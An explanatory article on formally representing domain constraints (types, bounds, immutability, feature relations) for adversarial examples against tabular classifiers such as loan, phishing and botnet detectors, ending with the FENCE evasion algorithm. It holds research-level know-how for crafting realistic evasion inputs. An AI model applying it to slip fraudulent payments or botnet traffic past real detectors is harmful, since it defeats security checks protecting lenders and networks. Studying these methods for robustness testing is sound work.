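# Formal representation of domain constraints for tabular adversarial examples

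## Why an altered table row can be impossible

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a model mislabel an image. Many models used by banks, hospitals and security teams work on tables instead. A tabular classifier takes one row, a list of values for features such as a loan's amount and term, and assigns it to a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". An attacker changes some of these values. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud detector that passes a fraudulent payment as legitimate when its amount changes from 100 euros to 101.

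A small change to a table row can make it describe something impossible, such as a loan whose monthly payment does not match its terms, whereas almost any small change to an image leaves another image. Domain constraints are the conditions a row must meet to describe something that could exist. Researchers write them as formulas so that an attack algorithm can satisfy them and a program can check the result.

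### The limit on the size of the change

Let x be the original row, a list of d numbers, let y be its correct class, and let f be the classifier. The attacker picks a list of changes δ, also d numbers long, and submits x + δ. The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from work on images and has two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the model makes an error on the altered input. The second is that the altered input lies within ε of the original, where ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. This size is the straight-line distance between the two inputs when p = 2, the largest change to any single feature when p = ∞, and the number of changed features when p = 0.

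*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives two reasons for keeping changes to an image within a small perturbation ball. People would still label the picture the same way, so if the model's answer changes, the new answer is a mistake. The limit also keeps the input from turning into random noise. Both conditions are easy to meet with pixels. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) mentions only one limit on a pixel, that its value stays between 0 and 255. If an attacker raises one pixel from 120 to 123, the new value is valid, and no other pixel has to change to match it.

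Keeping an altered row inside the ball around the original guarantees neither that its true label is unchanged nor that it still means something. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk, and a model that rejects the loan is right to do so. The same review reports that Kireev and colleagues count an attack on a table as a threat whenever the attacker achieves their goal with a feasible row, even if the true label has changed. It is harder to dismiss the problem of a row that no longer means anything.

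### A loan that could not exist

Several studies of these attacks use loan records published by the lender Lending Club. *Datasets*, a part of the documentation for the tabular attack benchmark TabularBench, describes the version known as LCLD. Each row is a loan that Lending Club approved, and the label shows whether the borrower repaid it or the lender wrote it off. About 20% of the loans were written off.

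Take a row of this kind: a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, with a monthly instalment of 332.14, to a borrower with 8 open accounts and 20 accounts in total. TabularBench includes two simple rules that apply to it. The term can only be 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give a third, which ties the instalment I to the amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T:

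I = L · R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1)

Each month the debt grows by a factor of 1 + R and then falls by the instalment I, so after T months it is L(1+R)^T − I((1+R)^T − 1)/R. Setting this to zero and solving for I gives the formula. For the loan above, 1.01^36 is about 1.430769, so I = 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.430769 / 0.430769 = 332.14.

Now suppose the attacker changes only the term, to 60 months. That is a permitted term, and every value in the row still looks ordinary by itself. But a 60-month loan with the same amount and interest rate has an instalment of 222.44, and the row still lists 332.14. Paying 332.14 a month clears the debt with the 36th payment, so the altered row implies 24 more payments, worth about 7,971, after the debt is repaid.

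| Feature | Original row | Term changed alone | Term and instalment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Monthly rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Term (months) | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| Instalment | 332.14 | 332.14 | 222.44 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total accounts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Meets all three rules | yes | no | yes |

Changing a loan's term from 36 to 60 months alters only one feature, the fewest possible, but it is a large change by distance. Simonetto and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed a straight-line distance of 0.2 on the loan data. On that scale, the change in term is 1. Changes well within the limit can also break the rules, because the limit restricts how far the row moves but doesn't ensure that its figures still agree. Raising the rescaled term by 0.05 gives a loan of 37.2 months. Raising the amount by 1%, to 10,100,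 implies an instalment of 335.46, while the row still has 332.14.

Altered rows in other kinds of table can be impossible in similar ways. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failed attack on a detector of phishing pages. One feature records whether a page's code uses a certain email function, so it can only be 0 or 1, but the attack sets it to 0.5. The same altered row has 100% of the page's links empty and 20% of them leading to other sites, which is also impossible. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, mentions payment records whose card type is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

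Standard attacks often produce impossible rows. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from image research, starts at the original input, moves each feature a small step in the direction that raises the model's error, pulls the result back into the ball, and repeats. Simonetto and colleagues ran it without the constraints against a neural network on 4,000 of the loans. The network gave a wrong answer on 22.20% of them, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. On CTU-13, a table of network traffic in which the model has to spot machines under a hacker's control, PGD caused a wrong answer on all 389 rows, and again none was valid. For the loans, the instalment formula alone explains much of this result. The rows that satisfy an equation form a thin surface in the space of all rows, and an attack that shifts many features at once without regard for that surface is very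 unlikely to end on it. Zeng and colleagues ran a newer gradient attack without the constraints on their own version of the loan data, and about 0.1% of the altered rows were feasible.

The network is still vulnerable. Simonetto and colleagues also built a search procedure that includes satisfying the constraints among its objectives, and it found a valid, misclassified row for 97.48% of the same loans. Testing this network only with PGD would therefore have badly underestimated the attacker's success, giving about 22% if the tester ignored the constraints and zero if the tester threw out the invalid rows.

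### Feature map, problem space and constraint set

A loan is an agreement between two parties, and its row in a table is a list of numbers that somebody computed from it. Pierazzi and colleagues give general terms for this distinction. The problem space, Z, is the set of real objects in some domain, such as loans, programs, web pages or PDF files. The feature space, X, is the set of numeric rows that the model takes as input. The feature map, φ, turns an object z into its row x, so φ(z) = x.

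In most domains φ has no inverse. Two different web pages can have the same counts of links and characters, and so the same row. Some rows are not the output of φ for any object. For example, the row with the 60-month term and the payment of 332.14 a month is a valid point in the space of numbers, but no loan maps to it. The difference between objects and rows hardly matters for images, because an image is its pixel values, and anyone can display an altered list of them on a screen.

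Because nobody can list every row that φ might produce, researchers write down conditions that real objects always meet and translate them into formulas about feature values. These formulas form the constraint set, Ω. If they are right, every row computed from a real object satisfies all of them. This is written x ⊨ Ω and read "x satisfies Ω", using a sign that Pierazzi and colleagues borrowed from model theory, a branch of logic. A row that satisfies Ω is valid, but it is realizable only if the attacker could make a real object that produces it.

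Authors differ slightly in what they put to the left of ⊨. Pierazzi and colleagues write δ ⊨ Ω, which applies the constraints to the change, and they include the limit on the change's size in Ω. In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues wrote x + δ ⊨ Ω, which applies the constraints to the altered row, and they kept the size limit separate. Ben-Tov and colleagues do the same but call the constraint set T.

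### The attack problem

With Ω in hand, the definition from image research needs one more condition. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,  and  x + δ ⊨ Ω

The same row has to meet all three conditions. In the loan example, the model correctly classifies the applicant as likely to default. The attacker wants a row that is close to the original, that the model classifies as "will repay", and that could be a loan on the lender's books.

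The second condition, which keeps the change within a ball of radius ε, is still needed alongside the third, even though the change no longer has to be invisible to the eye. Simonetto and colleagues point out that with a large enough ε an attack always succeeds, because any genuine row from the target class then qualifies. An attack on the loan model would then amount to submitting someone else's application. In some systems people also check the records by hand and might notice a large alteration. Ben-Tov and colleagues emphasize the attacker's effort and replace the ball with a budget, Cost(δ) ≤ B, where the cost grows with both the number of features changed and how far each one moves.

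The second and third conditions also interact. The valid 60-month row in the table above satisfies every relation but lies outside the ball of radius 0.2, because the only permitted term other than 36 is a full unit away. An attacker who stays within that ball therefore cannot validly change the term of a 36-month loan. The attacker has to change the amount and other features that can move by small steps, and adjust the instalment to match each time.

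### Four families of constraint

The 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues sorts the formulas in Ω into four families:

- Type constraints settle whether a feature takes continuous, discrete or categorical values, so a count of open accounts is a whole number.
- Bounds set the lowest and highest value of a feature, which TabularBench takes for the loan data from the extremes in the training set.
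- Immutability constraints mark the features that the attacker cannot change: a borrower can ask for a different amount or term, as Zeng and colleagues note, but cannot edit the records of a credit bureau.
- Relation constraints link two or more features, as the instalment formula does, and as the rule on open and total accounts does.

One small formal language is enough to express all four.

Attacks often cover only some of these constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who treat types and bounds together as structural constraints, found that 38 of the 53 studies they examined handled structure, 33 handled immutability and 28 handled relations. Only 13 handled all three. Relations are handled least often, probably because they take the most work. Someone has to know the domain well enough to write down the instalment formula, or has to extract such rules from data.

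*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models on two tables of network traffic and still lets the attacker change every feature. The paper notes that its largest changes may be unrealistic for some of the network features, and it leaves constraints on mutability, type, range and relationships between features to future evaluations.

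## Types, bounds and immutable features

Type, bound and immutability constraints each concern a single feature, yet attacks often break them. Writing them down involves choices that look minor, such as where to take an upper bound from or whether to treat an instalment as immutable, but these choices can determine whether an attack has thousands of rows to choose from or none.

### Feature types and permitted values

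Papers on constraints usually use f for a feature's value in the altered row and h for the classifier. A type constraint then has the form f ∈ V, where V is the set of values the feature can take.

| Type | Permitted values | Example from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | every number in a range | monthly interest rate |
| Integer | the whole numbers in a range | number of open accounts |
| Ordinal | a finite list with an order | credit grade, A to G |
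| Categorical | a finite list without an order | housing: rents, has a mortgage, owns |

Authors often merge the two middle types. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) call the merged type "discrete", and Ben-Tov and colleagues call it "ordinal". Once the grades are numbered 1 to 7, both types take whole numbers in a range, so merging them doesn't harm validity checks, but it does affect distance. Going from 8 open accounts to 10 is twice the change of going from 8 to 9, but there is no basis for saying that grade C is twice as far from A as B is.

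Some tables have few or no continuous features. Adult, one of the tables that Ben-Tov and colleagues attack, is used to predict whether a person's income passes a threshold. Its 13 features are all discrete, seven of them categorical and six ordinal. The permitted rows of such a table form a finite grid. A gradient step changes each feature by an arbitrary fraction, so it will almost always land between grid points.

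### What the encoding adds

A neural network multiplies and adds its inputs, so whoever prepares the table has to turn categories into numbers. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order that they don't have. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column instead, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. With the three housing categories above, a tenant becomes (1, 0, 0). The encoding brings two constraints of its own for a block of k columns:

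fⱼ ∈ {0, 1} for every column j,  and  f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ = 1

A one-hot block must have binary entries that sum to one. Each rule excludes blocks that the other allows. The block (0.5, 0.5, 0) sums to one but describes someone who is half tenant and half mortgage holder, and (1, 1, 0) is binary but describes someone who is both. Of the eight binary blocks with three columns, only three sum to one.

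Ordinary bounds are too weak to replace these rules. *TabularBench* (2024) counts 28 features in the loan table. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) count 47 columns after one-hot encoding and use 94 boundary conditions, a lower and an upper bound for each column. The bounds on a one-hot column are 0 and 1, so the invalid encoding (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfies all of them.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a network traffic classifier built from decision trees, with and without the encoding rules. The classifier used four features: the bytes sent by the source, the longest gap between its packets, the protocol, and the connection state, such as RST for a connection that a computer has reset. The last two were one-hot encoded. The model classified 99.3% of 1,000 test rows correctly. The attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, comes from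 image research and needs only the model's predictions.

Without the rules, the attack changed the model's answer on 81.8% of the rows, but the columns for the connection's state contained values as high as 247,739. Each of those columns averaged more than 700, whereas in valid rows the averages of all the columns in the block add up to 1. This is probably because the attack searched every column over one common range, as it would with pixels, and byte counts run far above 1. Such values still work on the model because a decision tree only compares a column with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, 247,739 has the same effect as 1. About 800 of the 1,000 rows had an entry in each of the state columns, so the model was mostly classifying connections in many states at once.

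Silva and colleagues then added a correction step that rounds the byte count and, in each one-hot block, sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. The share of changed answers fell to 42.9%. When the attacker specifically wanted the answer "benign", success fell from 100% to 48.3%. Both rates fell partly because the correction ran after the attack had finished, so some rows that had fooled the model no longer did once corrected. A2PM, which takes the list of categorical features and their combinations as a setting from the start, changed the answer on 89.2% of rows, so this model was easy to fool with well-formed rows. The corrected rows aren't necessarily possible traffic, because the correction handles protocol and state separately. For example, a row that pairs the state RST (reset) with the protocol UDP would pass, although resets belong to TCP.

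The same evaluation also shows that penalizing invalid rows can remove a false alarm, but that finding a model's real weakness takes a better attack. Silva and colleagues' tool reduces the contribution of an altered row as its distance from the original grows past a threshold, with an extra penalty for invalid categories. This cut the 81.8% to 0.12%. With the penalties applied, the model's robustness score was 83 out of 100 under the uncorrected image attacks and 65 under attacks adapted to tables. In the worst case for each kind of attack, the scores were 73 and 13.

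A block of zeros, with no category active, is harder to judge. Silva and colleagues count it as invalid, although they note that it can occur in genuine data when a table lacks the column for some category. Many encoders drop one column and represent its category with all zeros. For a table encoded this way, the second rule becomes f₁ + … + fₖ ≤ 1, and a checker that requires the sum to equal 1 would reject every genuine row in the dropped category.

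Some networks replace the one-hot block with an embedding, a short list of decimal numbers that the network learns for each category. TabNet, one of the two architectures that Ben-Tov and colleagues attack, does this. The set of permitted values is still finite, because the block must equal one of the learned lists.

Encoding also affects distance. Changing a category turns one column off and another on, which moves the row by √2 (about 1.41), whichever two categories are involved. Simonetto and colleagues set a limit of 0.2 for the rescaled loan data, so no valid row can differ from the original in a category or a yes/no column, which effectively makes all of those features immutable. *TabularBench* uses a standard limit of 0.5 and also tests 5, which on the same scale would allow up to twelve changes of category.

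Scaling can turn whole numbers into fractions. The usual method replaces a value v with s = (v − lo)/(hi − lo), where lo and hi are the ends of the feature's range. If the number of open accounts runs from 0 to 90, eight accounts become 0.0889, nine become 0.1, and every whole number becomes a multiple of 1/90. A count that runs from 0 to 7 becomes a multiple of 1/7, and the two permitted loan terms become 0 and 1. The permitted values are evenly spaced within each column, but the spacing differs between columns. Requiring the scaled values to be whole numbers would allow only 0 or 90 open accounts, so a checker must first undo the scaling and test whether lo + s(hi − lo) is a whole number.

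### Bounds from meaning and bounds from data

Some bounds follow from what a feature means. An age cannot be negative, and a percentage lies between 0 and 100. In the botnet data, the network limits packets to 1,500 bytes. Other bounds, like those for the loans, are the minimum and maximum in the training set, which gives every column two bounds without expert input.

If a genuine new row comes from the same source as the n training rows, each of the n + 1 rows is equally likely to hold the largest value of a feature. The chance that the new row exceeds the training maximum is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), and the same is true of falling below the minimum. With 94 bounds and 915,000 training loans, the chance of breaking at least one bound is at most 94/915,001, or about 0.01%, which is about 31 of the 305,000 test loans. The rate can be higher for smaller tables. The phishing data has 63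 features and about 8,570 training rows, so the same rule could reject up to 1.5% of genuine pages.

Bounds calculated from the training data fail when the source of the data changes. If the largest training loan is 35,000, the lender's maximum at the time, and the lender then raises the maximum to 40,000, every loan above 35,000 is out of bounds. The table below shows the results of applying both kinds of bound to four new rows. The meaning-based bounds require an age from 18 to 120 and an amount above zero. The training data has ages from 19 to 94, apart from one age mistyped as 999, and amounts from 1,000 to 35,000.

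| New row | Bounds from meaning | Bounds from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Loan of 40,000 under the new maximum | accepted | rejected |
| Applicant aged 18 | accepted | rejected |
| Loan of 4 billion | accepted | rejected |
| Applicant aged 300 | rejected | accepted |

The first two rows are genuine, but the sample's bounds reject both. Rejecting them biases a robustness test in the model's favour, because a real attacker could ask for 40,000, a loan size the model has never seen. The last two rows are impossible, and each kind of bound accepts one of them. For an amount, the best upper bound is probably the one the lender's application form enforces, since that is the limit an attacker faces.

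An incorrect minimum or maximum also distorts the size of the permitted change. Ben-Tov and colleagues let each ordered feature move by at most 1/30 of its range. If ages run from 19 to 94, the limit is 2.5 years. If a typing error raises the maximum to 999, the limit becomes nearly 33 years.

Lists of permitted values go out of date in the same way. An example in the TabularBench documentation replaces the rule that a loan term is 36 or 60 months with one that also allows 48. A lender that introduced 48-month loans would need that edit, or its checker would reject them all as impossible.

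### Missing values and sentinel codes

Genuine rows often have blanks. Simonetto and colleagues dropped every loan feature that was unset in more than 30% of the training rows, so the features they kept could still be blank in up to 30% of those rows. Most models need a number in every column, so a preparation step has to fill the blanks. It may use a typical value such as the median, or a sentinel code, which is a number outside the normal range, commonly −1, that stands for "missing" or "does not apply".

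Take a ratio of debt to income that is normally between 0 and 5, with −1 for applicants who have no income. Bounds from the training data would run from −1 to 5 and accept −0.4, which means nothing. The correct constraint has two parts joined by "or":

f = −1  or  0 ≤ f ≤ 5

Some integer features use a value as a code rather than a quantity. Suppose a feature counts the months since a borrower last missed a payment, up to 120, with −1 for someone who never has. Moving from −1 to 0 is a step of only 1/121 of the range, well within any usual limit, but it turns a perfect payment record into a payment missed this month. The type and the bounds allow both values, so only a rule about the change can exclude this step, for instance that f = −1 exactly when the original value was −1. Whether that rule is right depends on the system. If the code stands for an optional form field left empty, an attacker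 can produce it by leaving the field empty.

Filling a missing value with a typical one hides the gap. The checker cannot distinguish a borrower with a median income from one who left the field blank, and the filled-in value may contradict other features, so that a genuine row breaks a relation constraint. An extra yes/no column that records the blank solves the first problem but adds an encoding rule that the feature must equal the fill value whenever that column is 1. Ratios whose denominator can be zero raise a similar issue, and TabularBench has a division operator that takes a fallback value for this case. The fallback must match the value used during data preparation, or every genuine row with a zero denominator will fail the check.

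### State constraints and change constraints

Types, bounds and encoding rules are state constraints, because the altered row alone settles whether they hold. Immutability is a change constraint, which compares the altered row with the original. To write such comparisons, the constraint language of Simonetto and colleagues includes the symbol xᵢ for the value of feature i in the original row. An immutable feature satisfies

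f = xᵢ

and a feature that may only grow satisfies

f ≥ xᵢ

In a yes/no column, the second formula lets a 0 become a 1 but keeps a 1 unchanged. For an immutable categorical feature, f = xᵢ must hold in every column of the block. Some authors penalize each change instead of forbidding it.

The botnet data has both kinds of change constraint. Of its 756 features, 324 are immutable and the attacker can change the other 432. The features count packets, bytes and connections on commonly used ports. The attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, presumably because the existing ones are needed to control the machine, but can easily add more. An altered row with 12 connections on a port is permitted if the original row had 10, but not if it had 15. The set of rows that satisfy a change constraint therefore depends on the starting row.

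If a state constraint is too strict, testing it on genuine data will show this, because some rows will fail. Change constraints always pass this test because an unaltered row is its own original, so f = xᵢ and f ≥ xᵢ hold even for a feature that any attacker could edit. A program also cannot learn change constraints from a table that records each object once, so they have to come from someone who knows what the attacker controls.

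This also affects defence, because a deployed system sees only the submitted row and not the original. It can reject a row with a fractional number of mortgages, but it cannot reject a row because a feature's value decreased unless it has its own earlier record to compare, such as an applicant's previous form held by a bank.

Work on recourse, the ability of a rejected applicant to obtain a different decision by changing their situation, uses the same encoding. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, write the change as an action a and require it to belong to A(x), the set of actions open to the person with row x. An immutable feature allows only aᵢ = 0, which is equivalent to f = xᵢ, and a feature that can only increase allows only aᵢ ≥ 0. They use integer programming to find the easiest action that changes a linear model's decision. The list of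 immutable features can differ between recourse and attacks, because recourse requires the person to actually make the change, whereas an attacker only has to get the new value into the row. Someone who cannot raise their income this year has no recourse through that feature, but could still overstate their income on a form that nobody checks.

### Derived features under immutability

A derived feature is one whose value follows from other features, as a loan's instalment follows from its amount, rate and term. Simonetto and colleagues treat as immutable the 19 loan features that the lender controls, but their description of the data does not name them. Because the lender computes the instalment, a careful reader might well include it, which would severely restrict changes to the amount, rate and term.

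Suppose that the rate and instalment are both immutable in the earlier example, a 36-month loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14, because the lender sets both. The borrower can ask for any amount, but at 36 months only the original 10,000 satisfies the instalment formula. At 60 months, the only other term available, the formula gives an amount of about 14,931, but no whole-number amount matches the instalment exactly: 14,931 gives 332.13 and 14,932 gives 332.15. The distance limit of 0.2 rules out changing the term anyway. All four features are therefore fixed, although the constraint set lists the amount and term as free.

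Letting the rate vary would not help much, because borrowing 10,100 over 36 months for the same instalment would require a rate of about 0.942% a month, and the lender sets the rate.

A feature that the attacker cannot edit directly may still change when other features change, so treating it as immutable is a mistake. A borrower cannot type in an instalment, but asking for 10,100 makes the lender compute a new one, 335.46. The constraint set should keep the equality that defines the instalment and leave out f = xᵢ, so that the instalment follows the amount and the term, which are free to change. Including both constraints also causes problems for attacks that repair their rows. The 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues overwrites a feature with the value that an equality implies, and if that feature is also immutable, each repair satisfies the equality by breaking the immutability constraint.

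Many systems compute features after the attacker has submitted an input. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes credit scoring as a system in which the applicant influences some features and the lender adds others, using formulas that may be secret. In the paper's model of the system, a monitor quarantines any input that violates a constraint and returns a rejection. The paper compares the same gradient attack with and without knowledge of the constraints, assuming in both cases that the attacker knows the types and bounds. On one neural network for the loan data, the attack reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 1.9% with knowledge of the constraints and left it at 68.1% without it. On phishing pages, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 21.7% with that knowledge and to 90.4% without it.

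These figures apply to a system in which the attacker supplies the whole row and a monitor checks it, because the evaluation counts every invalid row as a failed attack. If the lender computes the instalment itself, an applicant who submits only an amount and a term cannot create a mismatch, even without knowing the formula. The row will be consistent, and the model may still misjudge it. The 68.1% therefore overstates how safe such a lender would be from an attacker who doesn't know the formula. A fair test would alter only the fields the applicant fills in, compute the instalment from them as the lender does, and give the completed row to the model.

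Some computed features fit neither formula. The phishing data includes a page's Google index status and page rank, which come from outside services. The attacker cannot edit them, and they cannot be computed from the other features. If the phishing page stays at its old address, f = xᵢ is a reasonable approximation. If the attacker moves it to a new domain, the service assigns a new value, so a constraint that holds page rank at its old value no longer describes the page.

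## Relations between features

A checker that examines one column at a time would accept a loan whose term was changed to 60 months but whose instalment is still 332.14, so rejecting it requires a formula that links the columns.

Such relations have two origins, according to Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a doctoral thesis written in partnership with the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Some translate a fact about the real object. Others appear only because someone computed new columns from raw records, a step known as feature engineering. If a bank summarises a customer's payments by their smallest and their average amount, the smallest must lie below the average. (A customer with a single payment has the two equal, so the formula needs ≤ rather than <.)

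### Five forms

Most published relations take one of five forms. The examples below come from the phishing, loan and botnet tables of Simonetto and colleagues and from a classifier of malicious web domains that *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) attacks.

| Form | Example | Formula | Rows that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inequality | A hostname is no longer than its URL | h ≤ u | one side of a flat boundary |
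| Linear equality | The shares of a domain's traffic by content type add up to 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 | a flat surface |
| Non-linear equality | The instalment follows from amount, rate and term | I = L · R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1) | a curved surface |
| Conditional | A URL that contains "http" contains a slash | if a > 0 then b > 0 | a union of regions |
| Bound on an aggregate | A packet carries at most 1,500 bytes; a mean lies between the minimum and the maximum | B/P ≤ 1,500; m ≤ μ ≤ M | a wedge between flat boundaries |

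Linear inequalities are the easiest relations to handle because if two rows satisfy one, so does every row on the straight line between them. The rows that satisfy any set of linear inequalities therefore form a convex region, one without dents or holes. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than its URL. A URL of 60 characters with a hostname of 20 and a URL of 34 with a hostname of 30 both satisfy this, and so does the row halfway between them (47 and 25). The first URL is 40 characters longer than its hostname, so an attack could change each length by five in either direction without violating the inequality. A small change can only violate it if the row is near the boundary.

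An equality constraint allows at most one value of a feature once the others are set. Chernikova and Oprea give four shares, 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34, which add up to 1. Raising the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 gives a total of 1.36, which no real traffic could produce. A random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of hitting the one value that satisfies an equality. In practice the chance is tiny rather than zero, because computers round and checkers allow a small tolerance. For example, if an attack shifts a loan's instalment at random by up to 5.00 either way and the checker accepts an error of 0.01 either way, about 0.2% of the shifts pass. A second equality on other columns would cut that share by a similar factor. To satisfy an equality, an attack therefore has to compute one feature from the others.

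Nonlinear equalities add a further difficulty. Mixing two valid sets of shares gives another valid set because the constraint on shares is linear, but the loan formula is nonlinear, so mixing two valid loans usually gives an invalid one. Over 36 months, a loan of 10,000 has a monthly instalment of 332.14 at a monthly rate of 1%, and 392.33 at 2%. Averaging the two rows gives a rate of 1.5% and an instalment of 362.24, but the formula gives 361.52 at that rate. The 72-cent error is enough to fail a strict check.

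The curvature of the surface depends on which features the attacker can change. The instalment formula is non-linear over all four columns, but if the lender fixes the rate at 1% and the attacker cannot change the 36-month term, it reduces to the linear equation I = 0.0332143 · L.

For counts a and b, "if a > 0 then b > 0" means "a = 0 or b > 0", so the valid rows are those that satisfy either part. Unions like this can have gaps. A network connection may use UDP with a UDP service or TCP with a TCP service, but a row halfway between them describes no possible connection. The URL rule creates no such gap, because counts cannot be negative and it excludes only rows with some "http" and no slash. An attack that treats counts as continuous can satisfy the rule with a hundredth of a slash, then break it when rounding to whole numbers. The rule is also loose, because it accepts a row with one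 slash although an address that begins with "http://" has at least two.

Multiplying out the division in a bound on an aggregate usually makes the bound linear. For example, B/P ≤ 1,500, where B is the number of bytes and P the number of packets, becomes B ≤ 1,500 · P. This form also handles zero packets correctly, since it then requires zero bytes, whereas the division is undefined.

Whether the rule about means is linear depends on the columns in the table. With a column for the mean, m ≤ μ ≤ M is a pair of linear inequalities, although a second formula must then tie the mean to the total and the count. If the table has only the total S and the count n, the rule becomes n·m ≤ S ≤ n·M, which multiplies two features together. It is also weaker than the truth. Take three connections, the smallest sending 1,000 bytes and the largest 5,000. The rule allows any total from 3,000 to 15,000. But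 one connection did send 1,000 bytes and another did send 5,000, so the third leaves the total somewhere between 7,000 and 11,000. For two or more records, the exact bounds are

(n − 1)·m + M ≤ S ≤ m + (n − 1)·M

A row with a total of 13,000 passes the usual rule, and no set of three connections could have produced it.

### How many relations each table has

Simonetto and colleagues published counts for four tables in 2021, and in 2024 the group added WiDS, which holds medical records of intensive-care patients.

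| Table | Features | Relations | Linear | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 47 columns | 10 | 3 | 7 non-linear |
| CTU-13 botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 326 | 34 non-linear |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 4 | 3 non-linear |
| Phishing URLs | 63 | 14 | 7 | 7 conditional |
| WiDS patients | 186 | 30 | 30 | none |

The number of relations is a poor measure of how tightly a table constrains an attacker. The malware table has the fewest relations, but Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *Tabular Bench* that most of its features take part in each of them. One relation involves many yes/no columns, each recording whether a file imports a particular API function (a service that Windows offers to programs), and a column for the total number of imported functions. The total must be at least the number of functions marked yes, and it can be larger because some imported functions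 have no column of their own.

The 360 constraints for the botnet table may also include some that don't link two features. Simonetto and colleagues include both limits inherent in network communication, such as the packet size, and a change constraint that prevents the attacker from reducing the number of connections. They don't state how many of the 360 belong to each kind.

The classification of these relations also changed between papers. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues describe the phishing table as having 14 linear constraints and the botnet table as having 360, without mentioning the seven conditionals or the 34 non-linear formulas. They do not explain the change. The total for each table is the same as before, so they probably did not remove the conditionals and non-linear formulas.

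Some algebra would justify the new label. A limit on bytes per packet is non-linear as a ratio and linear once multiplied out, and if the 34 botnet formulas are all of this kind, the whole set is linear. The URL conditional can become linear too, provided that the counts are whole numbers. If no URL in the table contains "http" more than five times, the rule "if a > 0 then b > 0" is equivalent to

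a ≤ 5b

The inequality forces a to be 0 when there are no slashes and allows every possible a when there is at least one. It is not equivalent to the conditional for fractional rows. For example, a row with one "http" and a tenth of a slash satisfies the conditional but not the inequality. The instalment formula cannot be rewritten in this way, and the 2024 paper still describes the loan table as non-linear.

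But this is a reconstruction, and there is evidence against a deliberate rewriting. The appendix of the same 2024 paper repeats the old description of the phishing table, with seven linear constraints and seven Boolean ones of the form "if a > 0 then b > 0". *Tabular Bench* has the same mismatch between its main text and its appendix. More likely, "linear" in the main text is a loose summary, perhaps meant to contrast these tables with the loans. The appendix is a more reliable guide to whether a linear solver can handle the phishing constraints, and the formulas themselves are better still.

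The benchmark also has smaller inconsistencies in its constraint counts. The main text lists 9 constraints for the loan table, all non-linear, and 31 for the patient table, while the appendix lists 10 and 30. Two studies that report results on "the LCLD constraints" may therefore have used slightly different sets, though a difference of one constraint hardly matters for an attack.

### Feature families in FENCE

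Before there was a general way to write relations between features, researchers built them into the attack by hand. The most developed example is FENCE (Feasible Evasion Attacks on Neural Networks in Constrained Environments), which Chernikova and Oprea built for two security tasks, detecting botnet machines on a university network and malicious domains contacted from inside a large company.

In the botnet data, feature engineering creates relations between features. The raw version has one row per connection, with its port, type, duration, bytes and packets. The only constraints Chernikova and Oprea list for these rows are ranges, ratios and one-hot blocks. The engineered version groups all the connections on a port within one minute and records the total, minimum and maximum of each quantity, for 17 common ports and a remainder category. The classifier performs much better on the engineered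 version, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.97 against 0.70. But adding one connection now changes several columns at once, and their new values must be consistent with each other.

FENCE sorts dependent features into families. A family is a set of features that must change together, while features outside it can change independently. Each family has a representative feature, which the attack changes first. In the engineered botnet data, the features of one port form a family, and its representative is the number of packets the attacker sends in a connection.

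1. Compute the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, meaning how strongly the model's "malicious" score responds to each, and pick the feature with the largest gradient.
2. If the feature belongs to no family, move it one step in the direction that lowers the score, then pull the row back within the permitted distance of the original.
3. If it belongs to a family, find the representative and run the family's opening step. For the botnet data, this adds a fixed number of new connections on the port, if the gradient favours it and the network rules permit that protocol there.
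4. Move the representative one step according to its own gradient, then update the dependent features to match.
5. If the row now lies too far from the original, halve the step and try again until it fits.
6. If the model now answers "benign", translate the row back into raw data. Otherwise return to the first step, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The fourth step is where FENCE enforces the relations, with one update function for each form:

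- For a range, it clips the feature to the interval [a, b].
- For a ratio, where x must lie between a·y and b·y, it moves x and clips it to those limits, which depend on the current y.
- For a non-linear equality xᵢ = xⱼ/xₖ, it moves xⱼ, holds xₖ still and recomputes xᵢ.
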